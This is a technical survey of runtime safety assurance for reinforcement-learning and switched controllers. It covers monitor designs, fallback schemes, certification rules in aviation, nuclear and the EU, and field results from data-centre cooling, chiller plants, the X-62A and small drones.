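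Slow faults require a different test, which is to average the errors over a day. A leak that lowers the level by 0.15 metres every half-hour doesn't push the error past its limit under average demand. But the daily average should be close to zero, so an average of −0.15 metres would reveal the leak.

### Searching a pool that may contain bad controllers

Coverage is hard to prove in advance, so some researchers let the selector test the candidates on the running plant. They need to assume only that at least one candidate is suitable.

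*Online switching control with stability and regret guarantees* does this for a plant with unknown dynamics. The algorithm runs one controller at a time for a batch of steps. After every step, it compares the size of the state with κρᵗ‖x₀‖ + βW, the limit that designers also use to calculate dwell times. Here t now counts from the start of the batch, and x₀ is the state at that point. If the state exceeds this limit, the algorithm permanently removes the controller from the pool. It chooses among the remaining controllers based only on the costs it has actually incurred.

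With κ = 5.2 and ρ = 0.78, the values from the dwell-time example, each batch must last at least 11 steps unless the controller fails the check earlier. Suppose there are no disturbances and a bad controller makes the state grow by 10% per step. After four steps, the state is 1.46 times its original size, which is below the limit of 1.92. After five, it is 1.61 times its original size, which exceeds the limit of 1.50, so the algorithm removes the controller.

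The next controller has to start from that larger state, so ten such controllers in a row would multiply the state by 117. If 80 of 81 candidates were this bad and the algorithm tried them all first, the factor would exceed 10¹⁶. The proven bound also grows exponentially with the number of bad controllers. Without information about how the controllers work, an algorithm can rule out a bad one only by trying it. The state grows this way only during the search, so its average size over a long run approaches what a good controller would achieve, but a real aircraft could crash long before then.

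In a simulation of a drone moving in a vertical plane, the pool contained 81 controllers, and the designers' estimate of the drone's mass was deliberately wrong. Over 100 trials, the algorithm had much lower regret than a similar one that lacked the stability check and produced large spikes in the drone's position. A classical method that keeps the first controller to pass its check did better at first, but its regret kept growing because that controller was rarely the best.

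Sun and Jadbabaie address a harder case, in which sensors measure only part of the state. Their plant is linear, and each candidate controller comes with a model of the plant that it suits. The algorithm runs one controller for a fixed number of steps, called an episode, while adding a small random signal to its commands. It then applies two tests:

- **Stability.** The algorithm estimates the state at the start of the episode from the first few readings, uses the controller's own model to predict the last reading, and compares the prediction with the actual reading. A large gap suggests that the controller is destabilising the plant.
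- **Matching.** The algorithm measures how the plant responds to the random signal and compares this with the response in the model.

Estimating the starting state keeps the algorithm from blaming a good controller for the large state that a bad one left behind.

A controller scores 1 for an episode if it passes both tests, and 0 otherwise. The matching controller nearly always passes. A destabilising controller has at least a 40% chance of failing each episode, so its chance of passing ten in a row is at most 0.6%. A stable controller with the wrong model has at least a 50% chance of failing each episode. Before each new episode, the algorithm adds a bonus to each controller's average score, with larger bonuses for controllers it has used less, and picks the controller with the highest total. After a set number of episodes, it commits to the controller it has used most.

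With high probability this is the matching controller, and the search takes a number of steps proportional to N log² N for N candidates, compared with N² for their previous method. Going from 21 candidates to 81 multiplies the search time by about 8 instead of 15. The state can still grow exponentially in the worst case, but Sun and Jadbabaie expect this to be very rare because the algorithm soon favours the matching controller.

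They simulated the plant with the unknown gain, starting with the lowest-gain model when the highest-gain one was correct. The plant's output peaked at a lower value than with a classical supervisor like Morse's. They attribute this mainly to an extra rule that ended an episode as soon as the stability test failed. They had tuned both methods for this one scenario, so the result is weak evidence about other plants.

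### When no candidate fits

Neither proof applies if every candidate is wrong. The algorithm in *Online switching control with stability and regret guarantees* would probably remove all the controllers and stop. The designers can then loosen the check, for example by raising ρ from 0.78 to 0.89, and start again. If no suitable controller exists, they could repeat this forever, so the paper suggests limiting how far to loosen the check. But an aircraft still needs a controller after the algorithm stops.

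Sun and Jadbabaie's algorithm commits to the controller it has used most, without stopping or raising an alarm, even if that controller failed nearly every test. Designers could add an alarm for low average scores, since a matching controller should average close to 1.

A safer design would hand control to a fallback before the pool is empty. Suppose the fallback can recover the plant from states up to five times the original size. In the example with 10% growth, three bad controllers in a row multiply the state by 4.2 and a fourth would bring the factor to 6.7, so the search could try at most three before handing over. The designers must already have justified the fallback for this plant. Searching a pool can therefore improve performance, but it still requires at least one controller with a sound model.

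### Checking the model while the plant runs

A system can test the model behind its controllers instead of the controllers themselves. Fulton and Platzer do this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, with a method they call Justified Speculative Control. In their example, a learner drives a simulated car behind another and can accelerate, brake or hold its speed relative to the car in front. The designers write equations for the cars' motion, and a theorem prover checks which commands keep the cars from colliding if those equations are correct. A second program turns the proof into two tests that run at every step. One checks whether a command is among those proved safe, and the other checks whether the last change of state fits the equations.

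As long as every step fits the model, the learner may take only the commands that were proved safe, and the car provably stays safe throughout training. The check shows that the model has been right so far, but the next step may not fit. On the wet road, the check would reject the braking model as soon as the car braked hard, but the car would already be too close to stop.

If a step doesn't fit the model, the method lets the learner take any action, on the reasoning that a proof based on a wrong model no longer gives grounds for preferring one action to another. But this removes the restriction on the learner just when the situation has become unfamiliar.

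After 100,000 training steps, Fulton and Platzer tested the learned policies from about 12,850 starting states in which a safe policy was possible. The restricted policy never crashed, while the unrestricted one crashed from 82% of the states. However, the restricted policy fell too far behind the other car in 96% of cases and followed it steadily in only 4%. The experiment confirms that the restriction prevents crashes when the model is accurate, but neither policy would be usable as cruise control.

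They also made the model wrong by sometimes shifting the cars' relative position by two units. When the probability of a shift was 5%, the restricted learner crashed from fewer than 10 starting states. At 50%, it crashed from 41. When the learner was also rewarded for returning to states that fit the model, it crashed from 34, a difference small enough to be chance.

### Keeping several models at once

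*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) replaces the single model with a set. Each model has its own proof, and the learner may issue only commands that every model in the set permits. After each step, the algorithm discards any model that doesn't fit what happened. Fulton and Platzer prove that the plant stays safe if at least one of the original models is accurate and some permitted command always exists. The accurate model always fits, so the algorithm never discards it, and the learner never issues a command that that model forbids.

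Suppose the car starts with two models, a dry-road model with braking of 5 m/s² and a wet-road model with 2.5 m/s². At 20 m/s, it must assume the weaker braking and start to brake about 84 metres from the obstacle. But if it brakes briefly before then, for 0.1 seconds, and its speed falls by 0.5 m/s, the algorithm discards the wet-road model and the car can wait until about 43 metres. An active version of the method favours commands that help distinguish the models, provided they are permitted under every remaining model. If no permitted command can do this, the car continues to assume the weaker braking.

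Now suppose the road is icy and the brakes achieve only 1 m/s². Neither model is right, so the safety proof doesn't apply. If the car first brakes 84 metres from the obstacle, it hits it at about 15 m/s. If it brakes briefly 300 metres away, its speed falls by only 0.1 m/s, and the algorithm discards both models while the car still has enough room to stop. But the published algorithm allows any command that all the remaining models permit, so with no models left it allows every command, including accelerating. Alshiekh and colleagues' shield has a similar gap. Designers should instead have the system engage the fallback when no models remain. In this case, the fallback needs 200 metres to stop the car.

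Conditions can also change after the algorithm has discarded a model. If it discards the wet-road model on a dry stretch and the car then drives into rain, no accurate model remains. In one test, Fulton and Platzer restored the full set of models each time the car moved to a new task, such as from an intersection to a pedestrian crossing. This works only if the designers know when conditions may change.

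In 1,000 simulated training episodes with an unknown error in the car's acceleration, the new method had no crashes, while Justified Speculative Control had 204. The actual error was among the candidates, so this test confirms the theorem but doesn't show what happens when the actual error isn't among them.

Fulton and Platzer provide programs that help designers build the set by changing a model, its control rule and its proof together. For example, one adds a disturbance to the equations, and another lets a stationary obstacle move in a circle. Fulton and Platzer translated the run-time tests into Python by hand, and a mistake in that step could mean that a correct proof no longer applies to the code. They point out that verified translation tools exist, and a reviewer of a critical system should expect designers to use them.

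### Replacing the learned controller without a new safety case

If the safety argument does not depend on the learned controller, engineers should be able to retrain or replace the controller without repeating the argument. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, work out when this is true. They consider any program that proposes commands to a monitor, which either accepts a command or activates a fallback.

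A common kind of monitor fails their test. Suppose it checks each proposed command separately and wrongly accepts an unsafe one 5% of the time. If every available command is unsafe and the learned controller keeps proposing new ones until the monitor accepts, the chance of an unsafe command getting through is

1 − 0.95ᵏ

after k attempts, assuming the errors are independent. This is 40% for 10 attempts and 92% for 50. The controller doesn't have to be trying to defeat the monitor, since many planners routinely try again after a rejection. A new version that retries more often could therefore make the system less safe, even though the monitor hasn't changed.

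The monitor can solve this problem by certifying a whole set of commands before it considers any proposal. The number of proposals then makes no difference, because an unsafe command can get through only if the set contains one. Wan and colleagues prove that, for the worst possible learned controller, the probability of carrying out an unsafe command equals the probability that the set contains an unsafe command.

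For the whole system, they require three things. The learned controller must have no way to bypass the monitor, the monitor must certify sets in this way, and the designers must have proved that the fallback works. The probability of any safety violation during a run is then at most

Γ + Σₜ εₜ + η

Γ is the probability that the true state is ever outside the monitor's estimated range, εₜ is the probability that the monitor computes the set incorrectly at step t, and η is the probability that the design-time proof does not hold in practice. None of these terms depends on the learned controller, so the limit still holds if engineers replace that controller, even during a run.

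The εₜ terms add up quickly. A monitor that decides every 0.1 seconds makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so an error probability of one in a million per decision adds 3.6% per hour. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend a fixed calculation that always produces a safe set if the state estimate is right, which makes every εₜ zero.

Suppose the water tank's gauge reads 1.7 metres and may be wrong by up to 0.1 metres. The level could be as low as 1.6 metres, so with high demand the lowest safe command is −0.4, compared with −0.5 for a perfect gauge. A better gauge would give the learned controller more freedom but would not make the tank safer, because the monitor already allows for the error.

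Sometimes the monitor can't tell which of two situations it is in. Suppose a command is safe in one situation and unsafe in the other. Let α be the probability that the certified set contains an unsafe command in the dangerous situation, β the probability that the monitor rejects the command in the safe one, and δ a measure of how well the available data distinguish the two, from 0 to 1. Wan and colleagues prove that

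α + β + δ ≥ 1

A car that has not yet braked may get identical readings on wet and dry roads, in which case δ = 0. Holding its speed 60 metres from an obstacle is safe only on the dry road. A monitor that permits this 90% of the time on dry roads will also permit it at least 90% of the time on wet ones. To avoid the problem, designers can exclude wet roads from the operating domain, accept only commands that are safe on both surfaces, or use the fallback. Applying the brakes earlier would also help, because it increases δ.

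The guarantee carries over to a new controller only if the limits on the state estimate's error hold for any controller. Engineers often calibrate an estimator with data from the learned controller in use at the time. A new controller may take the plant into states where the estimator is less accurate, which would increase Γ. The limits must also hold for all the state variables together. The quadcopter's certificate uses 14 numbers, and if each had an independent 95% range, all 14 would be inside their ranges only 49% of the time.

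A library with a learned selector can meet these conditions simply. The certified set is the list of commands that the base controllers would give in the current state, and the designers check it before operation. Any dwell-time filter must be outside the selector so that retraining can't change it. The argument covers only safety, so the plant's operator may still want to test whether a new selector uses more energy or wears out the pump. The paper also assumes the design-time proof, so it doesn't reduce the work of justifying the models.

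### Aviation, nuclear and EU rules

European rules for learned components in civil aircraft are still at the proposal stage. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), existing standards such as DO-178, the main one for aircraft software, are insufficient because they assume developers work from requirements instead of data. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and EASA plans to extend it to reinforcement learning and hybrid systems later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*.

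In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed new version of its AI guidance that addresses reinforcement learning, with comments open until 12 August. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the agency as saying that its framework will at first limit how critical an AI system may be and prevent "adaptive or continuous learning" in safety-related ones. A selector that engineers train and freeze before flight could fit within these limits, but one that keeps learning during flight, like the algorithms that search a pool, probably could not.

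In a September paper for regulators in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) lists questions to ask about a proposed AI system. These include what the boundaries of its operating domain are, whether the evidence covers abnormal and extreme conditions, and how the operator will detect unexpected behaviour or declining performance. The questions closely match the claims about coverage and detection, but the list has no separate question about shared faults.

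EASA also suggests that AI tools used by approved organisations may not need qualification if something else fully and independently verifies their output. This resembles Wan and colleagues' principle, but EASA does not extend it to learned flight controllers. Designers who want to replace a selector without a new review would still need the regulator's agreement.

The EU's AI Act has been in force since August 2024, but its obligations apply in stages. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation regulation, and EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, which sets the terms for its rulemaking, aims to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems through aviation rules.

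Nuclear regulation is also at an early stage. Grosvenor and colleagues report that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in a 2024 assessment, expects physics-based models in roles that are significant for safety. The assessment lists several problems with learned components, including inputs unlike the training data and the lack of a reliable way to tell whether an output is correct. The commission anticipates autonomous operation in its proposed 2026 rule for very small reactors. Grosvenor and colleagues see nuclear and aviation guidance as converging on independent checks of learned components, but they acknowledge the documents range from research to proposed rules and don't form a single certification system. They also work for a company that develops such a system. The UK nuclear regulator's website hosts Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026),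 a report that is not itself a regulation.

### A safety argument for the quadcopter

Suppose Tsai and colleagues' quadcopter will fly short distances and hover in winds of up to 2 metres per second, with sensor readings that arrive up to 60 milliseconds late. The designers want to show that its tracking errors stay within the certified set whichever of the 81 settings the selector chooses. The table sets out the argument using evidence from their simulations.

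| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Within the model, no sequence of settings can take the aircraft out of the set | One matrix P satisfies the condition for every setting | Supported |
| Retraining the selector cannot invalidate this proof | The proof covers every sequence, and the aircraft stayed in the set even with random switching | Supported, if the selector has no other access to the motors |
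| The model matches the real aircraft within a stated error | The simulated aircraft stayed safe when it differed from the model, but by a looser standard than staying in the set | Open |
| Some setting suits every condition in the operating domain | All simulated flights in 2 m/s wind or with a 60 ms delay were safe, again by the looser standard | Open |
| The settings do not share a fault | All 81 use the same aircraft model, control law, sensors and motors | False |
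| The system detects departures from the assumptions in time | The design has no safety filter during operation | Open |

The designers could measure the model's accuracy by recording the difference between predicted and measured motion on a real aircraft, including flights with the fastest settings. They would then add the largest difference to the disturbances in the proof and check whether a certified set still exists. For the simple drone, no certified set existed under stronger gusts.

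The same calculation must cover wind and delay together, since testing each alone can miss a dangerous combination. The simulations that combined delay, sensor noise and model errors used wind of only 1.5 metres per second and again applied the looser safety standard.

Detecting late sensor readings is easier, because the aircraft can compare each reading's timestamp with its own clock. The fastest vertical setting in the library tolerates an estimated delay of 71 milliseconds, so an alarm at 60 milliseconds would leave a margin of 11 milliseconds. A monitor could detect other departures from the model by comparing the predicted and measured states at every decision, but the designers would have to inject faults near the edge of the certified set to show that it acts soon enough.

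Testing cannot make the 81 settings independent, so the designers need a fallback that does not use the same aircraft model and can land with separate sensors. A broken motor would still affect both the settings and the fallback, so the designers must either show that the fallback can land without that motor or exclude motor failure from the safety claim and keep the aircraft away from people.

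## How fielded systems divide control

The evidence in the quadcopter's safety argument comes from simulation, but several organisations have run learned controllers on real cooling plants and aircraft and published the results. In each system described here, the learned part issues its own commands, and either written rules or a human pilot can take over. None of them uses a learned selector to choose from a library of certified controllers. Most evidence about selectors comes from simulations and a few laboratory robots, such as Huber and Grupen's.

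### Google's data centres

Google's first system only recommended cooling settings, which staff then applied. Evans and Gao (2016) reported the energy saving in *DeepMind AI reduces energy used for cooling Google data centers by 40%*. Operators found that following the recommendations took too much effort, so Google let the system control the cooling directly.

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that reads thousands of sensors every five minutes and uses neural networks to predict how different actions would affect future energy use. It discards actions it has little confidence in, then picks the one that should use the least energy within the safety limits. The data centre's own control system checks that action against a separate set of limits before carrying it out.

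The fallback is the set of rules that previously ran the cooling. Operators can return to it at any time, and the system also gives up control automatically if it violates a safety constraint. A Simplex monitor, by contrast, acts before a violation. Waiting for a violation is probably more acceptable in a data centre than in a car, because temperatures usually change slowly enough for the rules to correct them.

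Over nine months, the improvement in energy used per unit of cooling grew from 12% to about 30%. Gamble and Gao measured this improvement against past performance, so changes in equipment or weather may have contributed. They gave up some savings for safety by keeping the system within a narrower operating range than it could have used. They do not report how often the fallback took over.

### Two chiller plants on alternate days

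*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) provides stronger evidence from a later experiment. Google, DeepMind and Trane, a provider of building-management systems, tested an adapted version of Google's algorithm on two chiller plants, which supply cold water for cooling buildings. One plant served a university campus and the other a complex with shops, flats and a clinic.

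The learned controller issued up to 12 settings every five minutes, including each chiller's target water temperature and the number of pumps to run. Conventional feedback controllers then adjusted the equipment to match. The learned controller resembled a selector in that it could decide when to switch between running the chillers' compressors and letting cold weather cool the water, but no certificate covered this switching.

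The engineers wrote 59 limits on the commands, which the software could enforce exactly, and 24 limits on later sensor readings, which it could only predict. Ten neural networks made each prediction, and the controller rejected a command if the average prediction plus one standard deviation exceeded the limit. Suppose the water must stay at or below 7.2 °C. If the networks predict 7.0 °C on average with a standard deviation of 0.3 °C, the controller rejects the command, because 7.3 °C is over the limit.

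To prevent wear, a dwell-time limit kept each chiller from switching on and off more than once every two hours, or 24 decisions. Before turning one off, the controller would have had to predict whether the others could meet the cooling load for two hours, but its networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. Luo and colleagues therefore used hand-written rules to choose how many chillers to run.

The plant's existing rules also served as the fallback. They controlled the plant by default, and an operator had to switch the learned controller on. Control returned to the rules automatically if the learned controller broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or failed to produce a command. Google or Trane could also switch it off by hand, after which Trane had to switch it back on.

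Each test lasted three months, with the learned controller and the rules running the equipment on alternate days. Luo and colleagues ignored the first two hours after each switch and compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The learned controller used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. The engineers had tuned the rules beforehand, so the savings did not come from comparing the controller with poorly tuned rules. Savings were smaller in hot weather and under heavy load, when the equipment ran near its maximum and the controller had fewer options. Both tests took place as the seasons changed, so savings might be smaller over a whole summer.

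*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) attributes the 13% to the commercial complex and the 9% to the campus, but describes the evidence as two live experiments "rather than a broad durable rollout".

### Takeovers caused by contradictory limits and bad sensors

Luo and colleagues don't say how many takeovers there were, but they describe some causes that don't imply the learned controller had chosen badly. At some steps, it had no permitted command because some of the limits contradicted one another. The buildings' managers had helped to draw up the limits but had never needed to state them so precisely before. The engineers found the contradictions by investigating these cases, and they also traced some takeovers to faults in the sensor data.

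The learned controller kept sensor readings within their limits about as often as the rules did. Both sometimes broke the limits, partly because the engineers had set some too tightly. So although the rules are a familiar fallback, they have no proven set of states from which they can recover the system.

Another episode shows how a needed takeover might not happen. The temperature limit applied to the reading of a thermometer in the main supply pipe. A chiller's own thermometer read 1.1 °C higher, so when the chiller was set to 7.2 °C, the pipe's thermometer read 6.1 °C. The learned controller came to set the chiller to 8.3 °C, which saved energy and brought the pipe's reading to exactly 7.2 °C. This was a useful correction if the pipe's thermometer was accurate, but if the chiller's was, the water was 1.1 °C too warm and a monitor relying on the pipe's thermometer would not have intervened.

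### Learned pilots on the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is a modified two-seat F-16 fighter that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for research. Trimble reports in *Four AI Agents Tested For First Time On X-62A* that programs from four companies controlled it during 17 hours of tests in December 2022. The US military's research agency, DARPA (2023), says these flights used simulated opponents and had no major problems, though some results differed from simulation.

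The programme then moved on to dogfights with an F-16 flown by a human. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over a total of 21 test flights. It describes the programs only as machine learning, so some may not have used reinforcement learning.

Safety pilots on board could switch off the learned program at any time. A separate automatic system, which dates from the 1990s, monitors more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current, an aviation news service. When the aircraft approaches a limit, this system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to the safety pilot. The team kept the system's core unchanged when it introduced machine learning, so developers could revise their programs without altering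 the protection.

Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but he does not say how often the automatic system intervened. The pilots may also have had very little time to decide, because the aircraft came within about 600 metres of each other at 1,900 kilometres per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second apart.

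There were also few flights. Even if all 21 had included dogfights and tested the same software, seeing no pilot takeovers would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a takeover rate of up to 13% of flights. The software kept changing, so the flights provide even less evidence about any single version.

Officials told Breaking Defense (2024) that the results were impressive but withheld details such as the win–loss ratio on national security grounds, so the size of the performance gain is not public. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, an account by one of the developers, says that keeping safety violations near zero was a priority and that the tests had strict criteria for stopping a fight, including a minimum altitude.

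### The X-62A and a standard F-16 in 2026

The early flights were easier than combat. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), written by an Air Force test pilot, pointed out that the X-62A did not use real-world sensors or face uncooperative opponents.

Tests in April 2026 added a real infrared sensor, and a learned program used its live data to intercept another aircraft, according to Kohler in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet over eight flights. The company does not say how many attempts failed, how often a safeguard took over or whether the T-38 tried to escape. In a parallel programme, the school tested new safety rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users, but Kohler gives no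 results for them.

In July, DARPA (2026) announced that a learned program was also flying a modified F-16 from the standard fleet. A pilot in the cockpit monitors the program and switches between human and AI control. The agency wants this work to lead to teams of uncrewed aircraft under human command. An automatic safeguard on those aircraft could not hand control to a pilot on board, so they would need a fallback that could fly them to safety by itself, and the flights so far have not tested one.

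### A monitor against a deliberately unsafe pilot

Engineers have flown this kind of model-based fallback on the X-62A, but with a human pilot in place of the learned program. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in September 2024 in which the pilot tried to break altitude limits, cross a boundary and pull too hard on the controls.

Their monitor keeps simulating a level turn of up to 180 degrees, which is the backup manoeuvre. It finds the smallest safety margin h along the predicted path and blends the two commands, giving the backup a weight λ that falls as the margin grows:

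λ = e^(−βh)

The backup has all the weight when the margin is zero. With β = 1, its weight is 37% at a margin of 1 and 5% at a margin of 3. With β = 2, those weights fall to 14% and 0.2%, so the pilot keeps more control until the aircraft is closer to the limit.

In one test, the pilot spent about 25 seconds trying to roll the aircraft across the boundary. The backup had nearly all the weight, and the aircraft flew along the boundary instead. In another, the pilot tried to fly past both the lower and upper altitude limits, about 5,700 and 6,900 metres, but the aircraft stayed between them.

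The blend caused the oscillation that van Wijk and colleagues warned about in hand-tuned weights. As the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, λ rose and fell and the aircraft bobbed up and down. Giving the backup more weight would reduce the oscillation, but the monitor was already intervening earlier than necessary near the lower limit. Singletary and colleagues accepted some oscillation so that the pilot would keep a meaningful share of control.

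The designers count all 14 tests as successes, although the force on the pilot briefly exceeded its 4 g limit by a fraction of a g. The monitor had capped the commanded force at 4 g, but on the real aircraft the actual force overshot the command, which could not happen in their model. They suggest setting the cap slightly lower or modelling the controls in more detail.

*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* had already paired a related monitor with a controller trained by reinforcement learning, but only in a simulation of the X-62A, according to the 2024 paper. The dogfights put learned programs in control of the aircraft under older safeguards, while the monitor tests used a model-based safeguard without a learned program, so neither tested the two together.

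### Both parts together on small drones

In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to inspect a spacecraft and tested them on small drones that imitated a spacecraft's motion. During the tests, a separate safety layer kept each drone within limits on position and velocity. They report that the system coped with real-world disturbances, but the drones didn't face the delays, radiation or fuel limits of a real mission.

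Takeovers can be hard to interpret. In an October 2026 experiment described in *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026), a learned controller flew a small fixed-wing drone at a stationary virtual target six times. In two of the flights, the pilot switched to a conventional stabilising mode just before the drone reached the target, but the drone still passed through it without any input from the pilot. Neither takeover shows that the learned controller was about to miss, although both would count towards a takeover rate of 33%.

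Handing control to the learned part can also cause a disturbance. In another of the flights, the throttle dropped as soon as the learned controller took over and needed 0.7 seconds to return to full power. Google's data-centre system includes a smooth transfer from learned control back to the rules.

### What a low takeover count can mean

Suppose three aircraft each record one takeover in 1,000 hours. The table gives three different explanations.

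| Explanation | Dangerous situations the learned controller causes | Share the monitor catches | Takeovers | Dangers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good learned controller | 1 | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| Insensitive monitor | 20 | 5% | 1 | 19 |
| Easy conditions | 1, but 20 in bad weather | 100% | 1, but 20 in bad weather | 0 |

The takeover count is the same in every row, so engineers need other evidence to tell the rows apart. If the monitor is insensitive, the log will contain dangerous states that it missed, provided an independent sensor recorded them. Engineers can detect easy conditions by comparing the takeover rate in good and bad weather.

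In the chiller plants, the learned controller broke limits about as rarely as the rule-based controller did, which is some evidence against an insensitive monitor. However, the records of broken limits rely on the plant's own sensors, and mild weather may have made the task easier. For the X-62A, easy conditions explain at least part of the good record, since the early flights had neither real sensors nor uncooperative opponents. Nobody can judge the other two explanations without the number of automatic interventions.

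Operators could settle much of this by publishing each takeover with its cause and the conditions at the time. They could also test the monitor by deliberately feeding it unsafe commands, as the pilot did for Singletary and colleagues, instead of waiting for the learned controller to make mistakes. If the tests are independent and typical of the dangers the aircraft will face, 14 successes in 14 tests show with 95% confidence only that the monitor works at least 81% of the time. Showing with the same confidence that it works at least 99% of the time would take about 300 tests without a failure.
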